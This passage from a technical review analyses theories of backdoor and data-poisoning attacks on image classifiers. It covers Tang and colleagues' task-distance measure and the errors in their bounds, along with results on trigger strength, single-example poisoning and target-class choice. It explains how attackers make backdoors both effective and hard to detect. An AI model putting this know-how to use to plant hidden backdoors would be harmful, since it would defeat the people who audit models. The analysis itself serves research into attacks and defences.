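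$$d(\mathcal{D}_P, \mathcal{D}_b) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{x, y} \left| \Pr\nolimits_P(x, y) - \Pr\nolimits_b(x, y) \right|$$

The distance is 0 if the tasks are identical and 1 if they share no labelled inputs. Task similarity is one minus the distance. The distance also determines how accurately the tasks can be told apart. Suppose someone picks one of the two tasks by tossing a coin and draws a single labelled input from it. If the distance is 0.2, the best guess about which task it came from is right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a blind guess. Pichler and colleagues use the same relation to bound how well any backdoor detector can perform.

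The values that Tang and colleagues report cannot be compared with those from similarly named measures that compare different things. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) applies total variation distance to descriptions of models instead of tasks, and some research on removing backdoors measures task similarity through the network's gradients.

Tang and colleagues chose their distance partly because they believed it was never smaller than the Wasserstein distance. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it depends on how far apart the inputs are. Gibbs and Su prove that it is at most the total variation distance multiplied by the diameter of the space, the largest distance between any two points. The claim by Tang and colleagues therefore requires a diameter of at most 1.

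Images do not meet this requirement. Tang and colleagues assume each of the $n$ pixel values lies between 0 and 1, so opposite corners of that space are $\sqrt{n}$ apart. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the diameter is about 55. If one task contained only a black image and the other only a white one, with the same label, the total variation distance would be 1 and the Wasserstein distance about 55. The mistake doesn't affect the definition of task distance, but it weakens one of their arguments about detectors, which relies on the bound.

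The two measures also differ for very small changes. Suppose one task contains only a single image, and another contains only a copy of it with one pixel brighter by 1/255. The Wasserstein distance between the tasks is about 0.004, but their total variation distance is 1 because the two images are different outcomes. An invisible trigger can therefore help make the backdoor task similar to the primary task only if the triggered images are also likely to occur naturally.

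### Beta, kappa and S

Nobody can add up the differences over all possible images. Tang and colleagues prove that it is enough to look at triggered inputs, provided that $Z$ is at least 1:

$$d(\mathcal{D}_P, \mathcal{D}_b) = \sum_{x \in A(\mathcal{B}),\, y} \max\left( \Pr\nolimits_b(x, y) - \Pr\nolimits_P(x, y),\; 0 \right)$$

For continuous inputs, an integral replaces the sum. The proof relies on both distributions adding up to 1, so whatever probability the backdoor task gains over the primary task on some pairs, it must lose on others. The total variation distance equals the total gain. Outside $A(\mathcal{B})$, the backdoor task's probabilities equal the primary task's divided by $Z$ and cannot be larger, so all the gains are on triggered inputs.

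Three quantities determine how large these gains are. The attacker chooses $\beta$. The trigger determines $\kappa$, which measures how much rarer triggered inputs are than their ordinary counterparts in the primary task:

$$\kappa = \frac{\Pr(\mathcal{B})}{\Pr(A(\mathcal{B}))}$$

If 10% of all road signs are stop signs in the backdoor region and 0.01% are stop signs that happen to have the right sticker, $\kappa$ is 1,000.

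$S$ measures how much the labels differ on triggered inputs. To compute it, one looks only at inputs in $A(\mathcal{B})$ and rescales the probabilities of each task so that they add up to 1 there. $S$ is the total variation distance between the two rescaled distributions:

$$S = \sum_{x \in A(\mathcal{B}),\, y} \max\left( \Pr\nolimits_b(x, y \mid A(\mathcal{B})) - \Pr\nolimits_P(x, y \mid A(\mathcal{B})),\; 0 \right)$$

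If the same triggered inputs are common in both tasks, $S$ depends only on the label probabilities. If different ones are common, $S$ also includes that difference. For instance, stickers may naturally appear mostly on old, faded stop signs, while the attacker puts them on stop signs of every age.

Tang and colleagues limit their analysis to $\kappa \geq 1$ and $1/\kappa \leq \beta \leq 1$. If $\kappa$ were below 1, triggered inputs would be more common in nature than their ordinary counterparts, so the backdoored model would misclassify a large part of its normal inputs and somebody would notice. Keeping $\beta$ at or below 1 limits the poisoning rate within the affected class to 50%. The condition $\beta \geq 1/\kappa$ means that triggered inputs are at least as common in the backdoor task as they are naturally, and it guarantees $Z \geq 1$. The researchers also ran some attacks with a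 smaller $\beta$, which this theory does not cover.

Within these limits, the distance must lie in the range

$$\max\left( \frac{\beta}{Z} - \frac{1}{\kappa},\; \frac{\beta S}{Z} \right) \Pr(\mathcal{B}) \;\leq\; d(\mathcal{D}_P, \mathcal{D}_b) \;\leq\; \frac{\beta}{Z} \Pr(\mathcal{B})$$

The upper limit is the total probability of triggered inputs in the backdoor task, since the gain on these inputs cannot exceed it. The lower limit has a part with $\kappa$ and a part with $S$. The part with $\kappa$ is the difference that remains when both tasks assign the same labels, because triggered inputs are still more common in one task than in the other. The part with $S$ is the difference caused by different labels, which remains even if triggered inputs are similarly common in both tasks.

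The lower limit printed by Tang and colleagues is slightly different:

$$\left( \frac{\beta}{Z} - \frac{1 - S}{\kappa} \right) \Pr(\mathcal{B})$$

It is too high in some cases. Their proof relies on an inequality that fails for labels less likely in the backdoor task than in the primary task. The two versions agree when $\beta = 1/\kappa$. Then $Z$ is 1 and the distance is exactly $\beta S \Pr(\mathcal{B})$, the smallest value an attacker can reach by changing $\beta$ alone.

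The distance also depends on the size of the backdoor region. A source-agnostic backdoor covers many more inputs than a source-specific one, so its distance will usually be larger even if the trigger is the same. To compare triggers fairly, Tang and colleagues divide by the probability of the region:

$$\alpha = \frac{d(\mathcal{D}_P, \mathcal{D}_b)}{\Pr(\mathcal{B})}$$

They also divide by $\beta$, because an attacker who adds more triggered examples increases the distance whatever the trigger looks like. The result, $\alpha/\beta$, is the normalised task distance. It can't exceed $1/Z$, which is close to 1 for the source-specific attacks they tested.

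### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has two labels, "stop" and "speed limit", and the attacker wants it to label triggered stop signs "speed limit". The backdoor region has probability $\Pr(\mathcal{B}) = 0.1$ and the attacker chooses $\beta = 0.1$, so triggered inputs have probability $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$ in the backdoor task before dividing by $Z$. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose every triggered sign has the same label probabilities.

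Let $\kappa$ be 10. Triggered stop signs then have a natural probability of $0.1/10 = 0.01$, the same as in the backdoor task, and $Z$ is exactly 1. If the benign model gives "speed limit" a probability of 0.05 on these signs and the backdoored model gives it 0.95, the gain for this label is

$$0.01 \times (0.95 - 0.05) = 0.009$$

The label "stop" becomes less likely, so it adds nothing to the distance. The task distance is 0.009, $\alpha$ is 0.09 and $\alpha/\beta$ is 0.9. The distance is small in absolute terms because triggered signs are rare in both tasks. Someone who drew 1,000 labelled inputs from each task could, on average, match all but nine of them.

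The attacker can reduce the distance by choosing a trigger that already makes the benign model unsure. Suppose the benign model gives "speed limit" a probability of 0.40 on triggered signs and the backdoored model gives it 0.55. The benign model still predicts "stop" and the backdoored model still predicts "speed limit", but the distance is only $0.01 \times 0.15 = 0.0015$, and $\alpha/\beta$ falls to 0.15. A model that reproduced these probabilities exactly would have an attack success rate of 100%, since that rate counts only the predicted label.

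Now keep 0.40 and 0.55 but let $\kappa$ be 1,000. Triggered signs have a natural probability of only 0.0001. In the backdoor task their probability is 0.01 divided by $Z = 1.0099$, or about 0.0099, which is 99 times as high. The gain for "speed limit" is

$$0.0099 \times 0.55 - 0.0001 \times 0.40 \approx 0.0054$$

This time "stop" gains as well:

$$0.0099 \times 0.45 - 0.0001 \times 0.60 \approx 0.0044$$

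Together they give a distance of 0.0098, so $\alpha/\beta$ is back up to 0.98.

| $\kappa$ | Probability of "speed limit", benign model | Probability of "speed limit", backdoored model | Task distance | $\alpha/\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0090 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.0015 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.0050 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.0098 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0098 | 0.98 |

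With $\kappa = 1{,}000$, the model's outputs do not affect the distance. Triggered signs are so much more common in the backdoor task that both labels gain probability, and the total gain depends only on how often the signs occur. The same is already true at $\kappa = 20$, where similar outputs reduce $\alpha/\beta$ only to 0.50. This row also shows the error in the printed lower limit, which would require a distance of at least 0.0057.

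To make the tasks similar, an attacker therefore needs triggered inputs that could plausibly occur in nature and outputs close to those of a benign model. Lowering $\beta$ to $1/\kappa$ would also align the frequencies, but this is rarely practical when $\kappa$ is large. With $\kappa = 1{,}000$, the attacker could add only 5 triggered pictures to a class of 5,000, and the patch attack on CIFAR-10 already worked poorly with 25.

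### Estimating the distance for real images

In principle, one could estimate the distance by training another neural network to tell labelled inputs from the two tasks apart. The network would play the part of the scoring function $h$. Tang and colleagues instead apply their formula to a sample of triggered inputs. They draw $m$ inputs from the backdoor region and add the trigger to each. If the backdoored model gives label $y$ a probability of $q_i(y)$ on the $i$th triggered input and the benign model gives it $p_i(y)$, the estimate is

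$$\alpha \approx \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{y} \max\left( 0,\; \frac{\beta \, q_i(y)}{Z} - \frac{p_i(y)}{\kappa} \right)$$

The printed version leaves out the division by $m$, presumably by mistake. The estimate requires the trigger function, the value of $\beta$ and a benign model for comparison. A researcher who planted the backdoor has all three, but a defender with a suspect model does not, so the task distance is a tool for studying attacks, not detecting them. The formula also treats the models' output probabilities as the true label probabilities of the two tasks, so its accuracy depends on how well the models were trained.

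The hardest part to estimate is $\kappa$. Counting images would not work, because a collection of 50,000 photographs probably contains no car that happens to carry the attacker's pattern. Tang and colleagues instead split $\kappa$ into two ratios, one for how probable individual images are and one for how much of the input space each region fills.

The researchers estimated the probability of an image with a generative adversarial network, which consists of two networks trained against each other. A generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator is trained to distinguish these from real photographs. After training, the generator produces images about as often as they occur in the dataset. Another algorithm works backwards from a given image to the random numbers that would produce it. These numbers follow a bell curve, so numbers far from the centre indicate an unusual image.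 The researchers did this for 100 ordinary and 100 triggered images. They used logarithms because the probabilities were as small as $10^{-100}$, too small to calculate with precisely.

To estimate a region's volume, they started from an image in it and measured how far they could move in a straight line before leaving the region. They repeated this in 256 directions from each of 32 starting images and averaged the lengths. In an attack that makes the backdoored model classify automobiles as airplanes, the ordinary region contained the images that both models classified as automobiles. The triggered region contained the images that the benign model classified as automobiles and the backdoored model classified as airplanes.

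The table shows their estimates for six attacks on CIFAR-10, with the average size of each trigger measured as Euclidean distance.

| Attack | Size of the trigger | $\ln \kappa$ | $\kappa$, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 2.37 | 5.98 | 395 |
| Wave | 2.72 | 6.05 | 424 |
| Trigger with hidden features similar to those of ordinary images | 2.86 | 4.01 | 55 |
| Tang and colleagues' own attack, designed for a small task distance | 3.13 | 3.07 | 22 |
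| Sample-specific | 5.96 | 10.72 | 45,000 |
| Composite | 17.37 | 17.93 | 61 million |

Large triggers tend to produce improbable images, and the composite attack, which mixes two photographs, produces by far the least natural ones. Among small triggers, however, size doesn't reliably predict how natural the image is. The patch changes the image least, but its $\kappa$ is about seven times that of the attack with similar hidden features. A small square of foreign pixels may be less natural than a slightly larger change spread over the picture.

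These values are rough at best. The volume of an $n$-dimensional region grows with the $n$th power of its width, but the method as described compares average widths directly. With 3,072 dimensions, a region 1% wider in every direction has about $e^{31}$ times the volume, and this correction alone would be larger than any $\ln \kappa$ in the table. The formula also overstates each region's probability. That probability is the region's volume times the average density over evenly spread points, but the formula uses images drawn in proportion to how often they occur, which come mostly from the densest parts. It's unclear how much of this error cancels out in the ratio.

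The published numbers are also inconsistent. For the attack with similar hidden features, $\kappa = 55$ and $\beta = 0.1$ imply that $\alpha/\beta$ is at least about 0.81, whatever the model's outputs are, but Tang and colleagues report 0.67. For their own attack, the minimum is about 0.53, but they report 0.37. Either the estimates of $\kappa$ are too high or the estimates of the distance are too low. The minimum values would rank the attacks in the same order, so the comparison between attacks may still hold, but exact figures such as 0.37 are unreliable.

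### Backdoors that are not perfectly trained

The theory so far describes what the attacker wants the model to learn, which real training rarely achieves exactly. The final report by Reese and colleagues contains a later version of the theory that allows for such imperfections. A team from Indiana University Bloomington, including Tang and several coauthors from the 2022 paper, contributed this version, so it is not an independent check.

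The new version explicitly calls the measure total variation distance and renames $S$ as $\Delta$. It keeps the construction of the backdoor task but calls it the ideal case and explains why it is ideal for the attacker. Heavy training on triggered inputs makes the model behave as if they were more common than they are, and therefore as if all other inputs were less common. Dividing everything by $Z$ spreads this reduction evenly, which is best for the attacker because no single ordinary input stands out. The limits on the distance are unchanged from 2022, so the lower limit is still slightly too high.

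Unlike an ideal backdoored model, a real one may respond to patterns that only resemble the trigger, such as a sticker of a slightly different shape. The team calls inputs with these patterns robust inputs. The more variation the backdoor tolerates, the more inputs belong to $\mathcal{B}$, and the task distance grows with $\Pr(\mathcal{B})$. An attacker who wants a sticker to work in rain and at odd angles therefore probably has to accept a larger distance.

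A backdoored model may also give different outputs from a benign model on some inputs without a trigger. The team calls these side-effect inputs. In the *BadNets* road-sign models, for example, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell by 12 points when the bomb was the trigger. To include such cases, the team replaces $A(\mathcal{B})$ with a larger set, $A^+(\mathcal{B})$, which contains every input on which the backdoored and benign models disagree. The earlier method for estimating volumes already came close to measuring this larger set, because it looked for disagreement between the models without checking for the trigger.

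The team states that the limits on the distance still hold with the larger set, but gives neither a proof nor measurements. The formula for the real backdoor task is also incomplete. It calculates the probability of each input in $A^+(\mathcal{B})$ from the ordinary inputs that the trigger function would turn into it, but it is unclear what those ordinary inputs are for an input that never had a trigger.

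Side-effect inputs raise $\beta$, but they also lower $\kappa$, because they occur naturally and so add to the probability of $A^+(\mathcal{B})$. The team links them only to $\beta$ and says that $\kappa$ depends on the choice of trigger. Suppose the backdoor region has a probability of 0.1 and triggered inputs have a natural probability of 0.0001, so that $\kappa$ is 1,000. If the models also classify 1% of ordinary inputs differently, $\kappa$ falls to about 10, although the trigger is no more natural than before. A low $\kappa$ for a real model can therefore mean that the attacker chose a plausible trigger, or that the attack damaged the model's ordinary behaviour.

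## How task similarity affects whether the attack succeeds

An attacker has a reason to keep the backdoor task similar to the primary task, because a backdoor is harder to detect in a model that behaves almost like a benign one. But the model also has to learn the backdoor, sometimes from only a few dozen examples, and a trigger that stands out from ordinary inputs is usually easier to learn.

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, works out one version of this conflict for kernel ridge regression. This method computes the output for an input by adding up contributions from the training examples, and nearby examples contribute most. Granziol uses it as a model of very wide neural networks. Suppose the attacker adds a cluster of nearly identical poisoned examples. They change the model's output at a triggered input by $\Delta f$, but they also make the output change more steeply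 around that input. A defender can look for this steepness, $\Lambda$, the squared gradient of the output:

$$\Lambda = \frac{r^2}{\ell^4} (\Delta f)^2$$

The distance between the triggered input and the poisoned examples is $r$, and $\ell$ is roughly how far the influence of a training example reaches. With $r$ fixed, doubling the shift in the output, $\Delta f$, quadruples the steepness that makes the attack detectable. The attacker can avoid this by making $r$ small. Reducing $r$ from $\ell$ to a tenth of $\ell$ raises $\Delta f$ from 61% to 99.5% of its maximum and makes the steepness about 37 times smaller. In Granziol's experiments with deep networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, attacks also began to succeed at poisoning rates too low for the trigger to show up in the model's curvature.

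In this theory, similarity between a triggered input and the poisoned training examples hides the attack. Task distance instead depends on how similar triggered inputs are to ordinary ones, and the evidence on that similarity is more mixed.

### Six attacks on CIFAR-10

Tang and colleagues compared their own attack, TSA, with five existing ones. All six aimed to make a classifier label automobiles as airplanes. BadNets uses a patch, SIG a faint wave, CB a composite of two photographs and IAB a separate pattern for each image. WB (Wasserstein Backdoor) makes the hidden features of triggered images resemble those of ordinary ones. The researchers varied $\beta$, the relative frequency of triggered inputs, from 0.1 (500 triggered images) to 0.005 (25 images).

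Each cell below gives the attack success rate, followed by the normalised task distance $\alpha/\beta$.

| Attack | $\ln \kappa$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.05$ | $\beta = 0.01$ | $\beta = 0.005$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 5.98 | 99.97%; 0.98 | 99.18%; 0.98 | 69.27%; 0.97 | 38.85%; 0.95 |
| SIG | 6.05 | 98.10%; 0.99 | 81.62%; 0.98 | 34.57%; 0.96 | 9.88%; 0.94 |
| WB | 4.01 | 83.38%; 0.67 | 72.29%; 0.49 | 32.97%; 0.23* | 7.69%; 0.18* |
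| CB | 17.93 | 86.69%; 1.00 | 78.18%; 1.00 | 55.09%; 1.00 | 45.92%; 1.00 |
| IAB | 10.72 | 98.09%; 1.00 | 92.58%; 1.00 | 54.37%; 1.00 | 20.13%; 1.00 |
| TSA | 3.07 | 99.85%; 0.37 | 99.21%; 0.34 | 92.83%; 0.32* | 79.07%; 0.25* |

In the cells marked with an asterisk, $\beta$ is below $1/\kappa$, where the theory does not apply. For these cells, Tang and colleagues report $S$, the difference in labels on triggered inputs, instead of $\alpha/\beta$.

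Four of the five older attacks have a distance close to the maximum, even though several were designed to be hard to notice. BadNets changes the image least, but a small change isn't enough to make the distance small. With $\kappa$ at about 395 and $\beta = 0.1$, triggered images are about 40 times as common in the backdoor task as in the primary task. This alone makes $\alpha/\beta$ at least about 0.97, whatever the model outputs. At $\beta = 0.005$, triggered images are only twice as common, and the minimum falls to 0.49. The reported value is still 0.95, because the backdoored model confidently outputs "airplane" where a benign model outputs "automobile".

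SIG uses consistent labels, which change how the model learns the backdoor but leave the learned behavior the same. A triggered automobile is just as improbable as before, and the attacker still wants the model to classify it as an airplane, so neither $\kappa$ nor $S$ should fall. The distances for SIG and BadNets differ by at most 0.01. SIG does need more examples, as expected with consistent labels, but its different trigger may also contribute. The set-up is also unclear, because Tang and colleagues describe adding the poisoned pictures to the source class, whereas a consistent-label attack normally poisons the target class.

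The natural features in CB's trigger may bring the two models' outputs closer together, but its mixed photographs are so improbable that the outputs no longer matter. IAB has a similar problem because its large patterns make the images less natural.

WB is the only older attack that reduces the distance substantially, and it has the lowest success rate in the table at every value of $\beta$. With 25 triggered pictures, it succeeds 7.69% of the time. Tang and colleagues suggest that reducing $S$ may make the trigger harder to learn. The last layer of a network receives only the hidden features, so bringing the features of a triggered automobile closer to those of an ordinary one leaves a smaller difference for that layer to use in telling them apart. If the features were identical, the model would have to give both the same label.

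The distance of 0.95 reported for BadNets at $\beta = 0.005$ seems to include only images on which the attack worked, which fits the definition of the backdoor region. At this $\beta$, BadNets fails on 61% of triggered automobiles. If both models confidently label such an image "automobile", it contributes only about 0.49 to the average, and the average over all triggered images would be roughly 0.69. For WB, the few successes may be images on which the benign model was already unsure, which would lower $S$ without any special skill from the attacker.

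### What the TSA attack controls

Tang and colleagues designed TSA to keep $\kappa$ low by limiting how improbable the triggered images are, and to keep $S$ low by holding the backdoored model's output probabilities on these images close to a benign model's. TSA also favours triggers that a network can learn easily, so that the attack still works with few examples.

The first two aims seem to conflict. A perfectly robust benign model would give a slightly altered image of an automobile almost the same probabilities as the original, so a backdoored model could label it "airplane" only if its outputs were very different from the benign model's. Real models are less robust. As adversarial examples show, a small change can bring an image of an automobile close to the boundary with "airplane", and the backdoored model's outputs then need to differ only slightly from the benign model's to change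 the label.

With 25 triggered pictures, TSA succeeded 79.07% of the time, while the next best attack, CB, reached 45.92%. TSA also had the smallest distance $S$ at the two higher values of $\beta$. Tang and colleagues claim it did at all four values, but WB had a smaller $S$ at the two lower ones. TSA was also hard to detect, and four of the six detectors they tried did little better than chance.

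Similarity does not always make a backdoor harder to learn, since TSA did not fail as WB did. Distance alone does not determine the success rate either. CB and IAB both have a distance of 1.00 in the table, but their success rates with 25 pictures are 45.92% and 20.13%. How easily a network learns a trigger seems to depend partly on something other than similarity. However, the comparison covers only one pair of classes, and some of TSA's advantage may come from the attacker's control over training, since BadNets needs only access to the data.

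### Why distance from ordinary data helps

Several mathematical theories predict that backdoors work best when triggered inputs lie far from ordinary ones. In *Understanding Backdoor Attacks through the Adaptability Hypothesis*, Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023) started from kernel-based models and hypothesized that, in an effective attack, the examples the attacker adds have little effect on the model's predictions for the original data, provided that the two sets are far apart. Their experiments with deep networks on standard image datasets support this hypothesis.

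A small example shows why distance helps with both of the attacker's goals. Suppose a model predicts by taking a weighted average of its training labels, where an example at distance $r$ from the input has weight $e^{-r^2/2}$. The training set has nine ordinary stop signs at one point and one poisoned sign, labelled "speed limit", at distance $d$ from them.

| $d$ | Probability of "speed limit" for an ordinary stop sign | Probability of "speed limit" for a triggered stop sign |
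|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3% | 15% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 45% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 91% |

At $d = 1$, the nine ordinary signs outweigh the poisoned one even at the triggered point. At $d = 3$, the ordinary signs are too far from the triggered point to have much influence there, and the poisoned sign has almost no effect on the ordinary ones.

The same seven researchers later turned this idea into a more general theory. Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, consider a classifier with two labels and an attacker who can change only the data. The attacker picks a random share $\rho$ of the whole training set, gives these examples the target label, and adds the same trigger to each of them:

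$$A(x) = x + a v$$

The unit vector $v$ is the trigger's direction, and $a$ is the trigger's strength. The theory assumes that ordinary inputs become less common farther from the centre of their class in any direction. Under the theory's definition, an attack succeeds if, as the training set grows, the backdoored model's errors on both ordinary and triggered inputs shrink at least as fast as a benign model's errors on ordinary inputs.

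Suppose one measures error as the absolute difference between the predicted and the correct probability. If the trigger is at least four times as long as the gap between the two class centres, measured along $v$, the errors satisfy

$$R_{\text{ordinary}} \leq \frac{R_{\text{mix}} + C h}{1 - \rho}, \qquad R_{\text{triggered}} \leq \frac{R_{\text{mix}} + C h}{\rho}$$

$R_{\text{mix}}$ is the model's error in learning the poisoned data as a whole, which normally shrinks as the training set grows, and $C$ is a constant. $h$ is the probability that an ordinary input lies at least $a/4$ from the centre of its class along $v$, for whichever class has the larger probability. It measures how far ordinary inputs spread towards the triggered ones, and more training data does not reduce it.

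The limits on the two errors differ only in their denominators. When 5% of the data is poisoned, the same quantity is multiplied by about 1.05 in the limit for ordinary inputs and by 20 in the limit for triggered ones. An attacker who poisons little data therefore runs a much greater risk that the attack will fail than that lost accuracy will reveal it.

A stronger trigger reduces $h$, and so does a trigger direction in which ordinary inputs vary little. For normally distributed data, the best direction is the one with the smallest variance, and the trigger's strength must grow at least in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. Going from a thousand examples to a million raises this requirement by only about 40%. The requirement grows because a benign model improves with more data, which makes the standard for success stricter.

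If ordinary inputs do not vary at all in some direction, an arbitrarily weak trigger in that direction succeeds. Wang and colleagues use this to explain why triggers that people can't see succeed. The dark bottom right corner of the MNIST digits comes close to this case, since even a faint grey dot there separates triggered images from ordinary ones. When there is no variation in the trigger's direction, the task distance is as large as possible, because triggered images never occur naturally, so $\kappa$ is infinite and $\alpha/\beta$ takes its largest possible value.

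Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. In one, they poisoned 5% of the training images with a small square in the corner and varied its brightness. On MNIST, raising the brightness from 1 to 30 on a scale of 0 to 255 increased the attack's success rate from 72% to 99% and clean accuracy from 82% to 99%. On CIFAR-10, the success rate rose from 51% to 99% and clean accuracy from 82% to 93%. The CIFAR-10 result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a brighter square isn't always a stronger trigger. The square replaces the original pixels, so a nearly black square can change a bright photograph more than a dark grey one does.

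### A single poisoned example

Wang and colleagues left open whether an attack can succeed when the poisoned share of the data shrinks towards zero. Their bound on the triggered error is not useful for a single poisoned example, because dividing by $\rho = 1/n$ multiplies the error by the size of the training set. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) write in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that Xian and colleagues partly answered the question. For one kernel method and normally distributed data, Xian and colleagues proved that a strong enough trigger can make up for a small poisoning rate as the training set grows without limit.

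Peinemann and colleagues prove that one poisoned example can be enough for the attack to succeed, even if the attacker has seen none of the other training examples. For a linear classifier, the attacker has to know the size of the training set, the learning algorithm and its settings, the range of the outputs, and an upper bound $R$ on the length of ordinary inputs. For networks with several layers, the attacker also needs a limit on how quickly the output can change near the poisoned example.

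The proof relies on the fact that in a space with many dimensions, a randomly chosen direction is almost at right angles to any given vector. Suppose ordinary inputs have length at most $R$, and the cosine of the angle between each of them and the poisoned example is at most $\tau$, a small number. During training, each ordinary example can then pull the classifier's weights along the poisoned direction with a force of at most $\tau R$, and all $n$ together with at most $n \tau R$. The poisoned example pulls with a force equal to its length. If it is somewhat longer than $n \tau R$, the ordinary examples can't cancel its effect, and the classifier learns the attacker's label for it.

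With 1,000 ordinary inputs of length at most 1 and $\tau = 0.1$, the poisoned example would in the worst case have to be more than 100 times as long as any of them. On real datasets, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a collection of spam emails, the researchers achieved a 100% success rate with much shorter poisoned examples and saw no loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs.

If ordinary inputs have no component in the poisoned direction, the backdoor changes only weights that don't affect the model's outputs on those inputs. The backdoored linear model then gives exactly the same outputs as a benign one on every ordinary input, so no test on ordinary data could reveal the backdoor, even though the task distance is at its maximum. A defender who inspects the training set may detect the attack more easily, since an example many times longer than the others is conspicuous. Peinemann and colleagues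 did not study detection.

Their theory also predicts that the attack works better with dissimilar inputs, but the required strength grows in proportion to $n$, much faster than the $\sqrt{\ln n}$ in the earlier theory. This is because a single poisoned example has to outweigh all the others, whereas an attacker who poisons a fixed share of the data adds more examples as the dataset grows.

### When a stronger trigger backfires

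*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) shows that using the strongest trigger available can be a mistake when the trigger is weaker at test time than in training, even if distance from ordinary data helps the attack. The two strengths can easily differ, because an attacker can edit training images freely but a sticker on a real stop sign has to stay reasonably small.

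Their theory assumes two classes whose inputs follow normal distributions with the same spread, and a linear classifier trained with a penalty on large weights. The number of training examples is of the same order as the number of dimensions, as is common with images. The attacker adds $a v$ to some examples of the source class and changes their labels, and the direction $v$ is unrelated to the difference between the classes. At test time the trigger is $a_{\text{test}} v$, with a fixed strength. The success rate is then

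$$\text{ASR} = \Phi\left(\frac{a_{\text{test}} h_v - h_\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1, and $\sigma$ is the spread of the classifier's scores. The classifier gives weight $h_v$ to the trigger's direction and weight $h_\mu$ to the real difference between the classes. When an input contains the trigger, $h_v$ pushes its score towards the target label, while $h_\mu$ pushes it back towards the correct label.

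For classifiers trained with squared error, the weight on the trigger has approximately the form

$$h_v(a) = \frac{c_1 a}{c_2 + c_3 a^2}$$

with positive constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$. It rises at first, reaches its peak at $a = \sqrt{c_2/c_3}$ and then falls roughly in proportion to $1/a$. The reason is that a strong trigger needs only a small weight. Suppose the classifier has to raise the score of a poisoned example by 10 to fit its false label. With a training trigger of strength 5, it needs a weight of 2. With a strength of 50, a weight of 0.2 is enough, and the penalty on large weights discourages anything higher. If the attacker then uses a trigger of strength 5 at test time, it raises the score by only 1 and the attack fails.

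Clean accuracy, by contrast, keeps improving as the training trigger gets stronger. Without a trigger, the poisoned examples are mislabelled members of the source class, and they disrupt what the classifier learns about that class. A strong trigger distinguishes them from clean examples, so the classifier can fit them without losing much accuracy on clean examples. The theory predicts this improvement only when training data is limited. With unlimited data, a strong trigger would shrink or enlarge the useful weights together, which wouldn't change the predicted labels.

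Flynn and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10's airplane and automobile images, with 5% of the training data poisoned. The predictions closely matched the results for logistic regression, a linear classifier. ResNet-18, a deep network, showed the same pattern over 25 runs. The attack's success rate peaked at a moderate training strength and then declined, while clean accuracy rose. For both models, the best direction was again one in which ordinary images vary little. The proofs do not cover deep networks, so this experiment is the only evidence that the effect extends to them.

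### Choosing the target class

The theories so far concern the trigger, but an attacker also chooses which class the model should mistake for which other class. This choice matters most when the backdoor has several target labels, because the model then has to recognise both the trigger and the original class. In *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder such backdoors are to learn by poisoning 0.2% of the CIFAR-10 training set with a white square. With one target label for all classes, the attack succeeded 87.8% of the time. The rate fell to 50.7% with five targets and to 43.8% with ten, one for each class.

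Earlier attacks assigned targets at random or gave each class the next one on the list as its target. The new method gives similar source classes the same target and picks a target that is very different from them. For example, cats and dogs might both become trucks. Classes are similar if a network trained on clean data produces similar hidden features for them. The researchers argue that a model can separate a group of similar classes from the rest with a simpler boundary, and that a dissimilar target avoids interference between the features of the source and target classes.

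| Dataset | Number of target labels | Average gain in success rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 5.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 9.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 (all classes) | 5.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 25.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 17.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 (all classes) | 5.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 20 | 22.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 100 | 14.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 (all classes) | 6.4 |

The average gains were 6.7 points on CIFAR-10, 16.4 on CIFAR-100 and 14.1 on Tiny-ImageNet, and the largest was 28 points. Clean accuracy stayed within half a point of a benign model's. When every class has its own target, no two classes share a group, so the gain of about 6 points in that setting must come from choosing distant targets. The much larger gains with fewer targets suggest that grouping similar classes often matters more. Tests of each change on its own confirmed that both help. However, with 0.5%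 of the Tiny-ImageNet data poisoned, the model did not learn the backdoor under either the old or the new assignment.

Choosing a target class less similar to the image's true class probably increases the task distance $S$ slightly. A benign model may give a cat image with the trigger a small probability of being a dog but almost none of being a truck, so $S$ is larger when the target is "truck". This hardly matters when the trigger is a white square, because images with that trigger are so rare in nature that the distance is already close to its maximum.

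### Which disagreements are real

Some of these results seem to conflict only because "similar" has several meanings. A trigger can change pixel values only slightly and still produce images that never occur naturally, so the success of invisible triggers does not contradict the theories that distance helps the attack. Granziol's result does not contradict them either, because triggered inputs in it have to be close to the poisoned examples but can be any distance from ordinary inputs. Research on removing backdoors uses another meaning, the angle between the gradients of the two tasks.

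The two groups' results on trigger strength are also compatible. Wang, Xian and colleagues use the same trigger in training and at test time, whereas Flynn and colleagues keep the test trigger fixed. If $a_{\text{test}} = a$ in the squared-error formulas of Flynn and colleagues, the average score of a triggered input rises steadily with $a$ and approaches the value for the target label, so a stronger trigger helps, as in the earlier theory. Both groups also find that the best trigger direction is the one in which ordinary data varies least.

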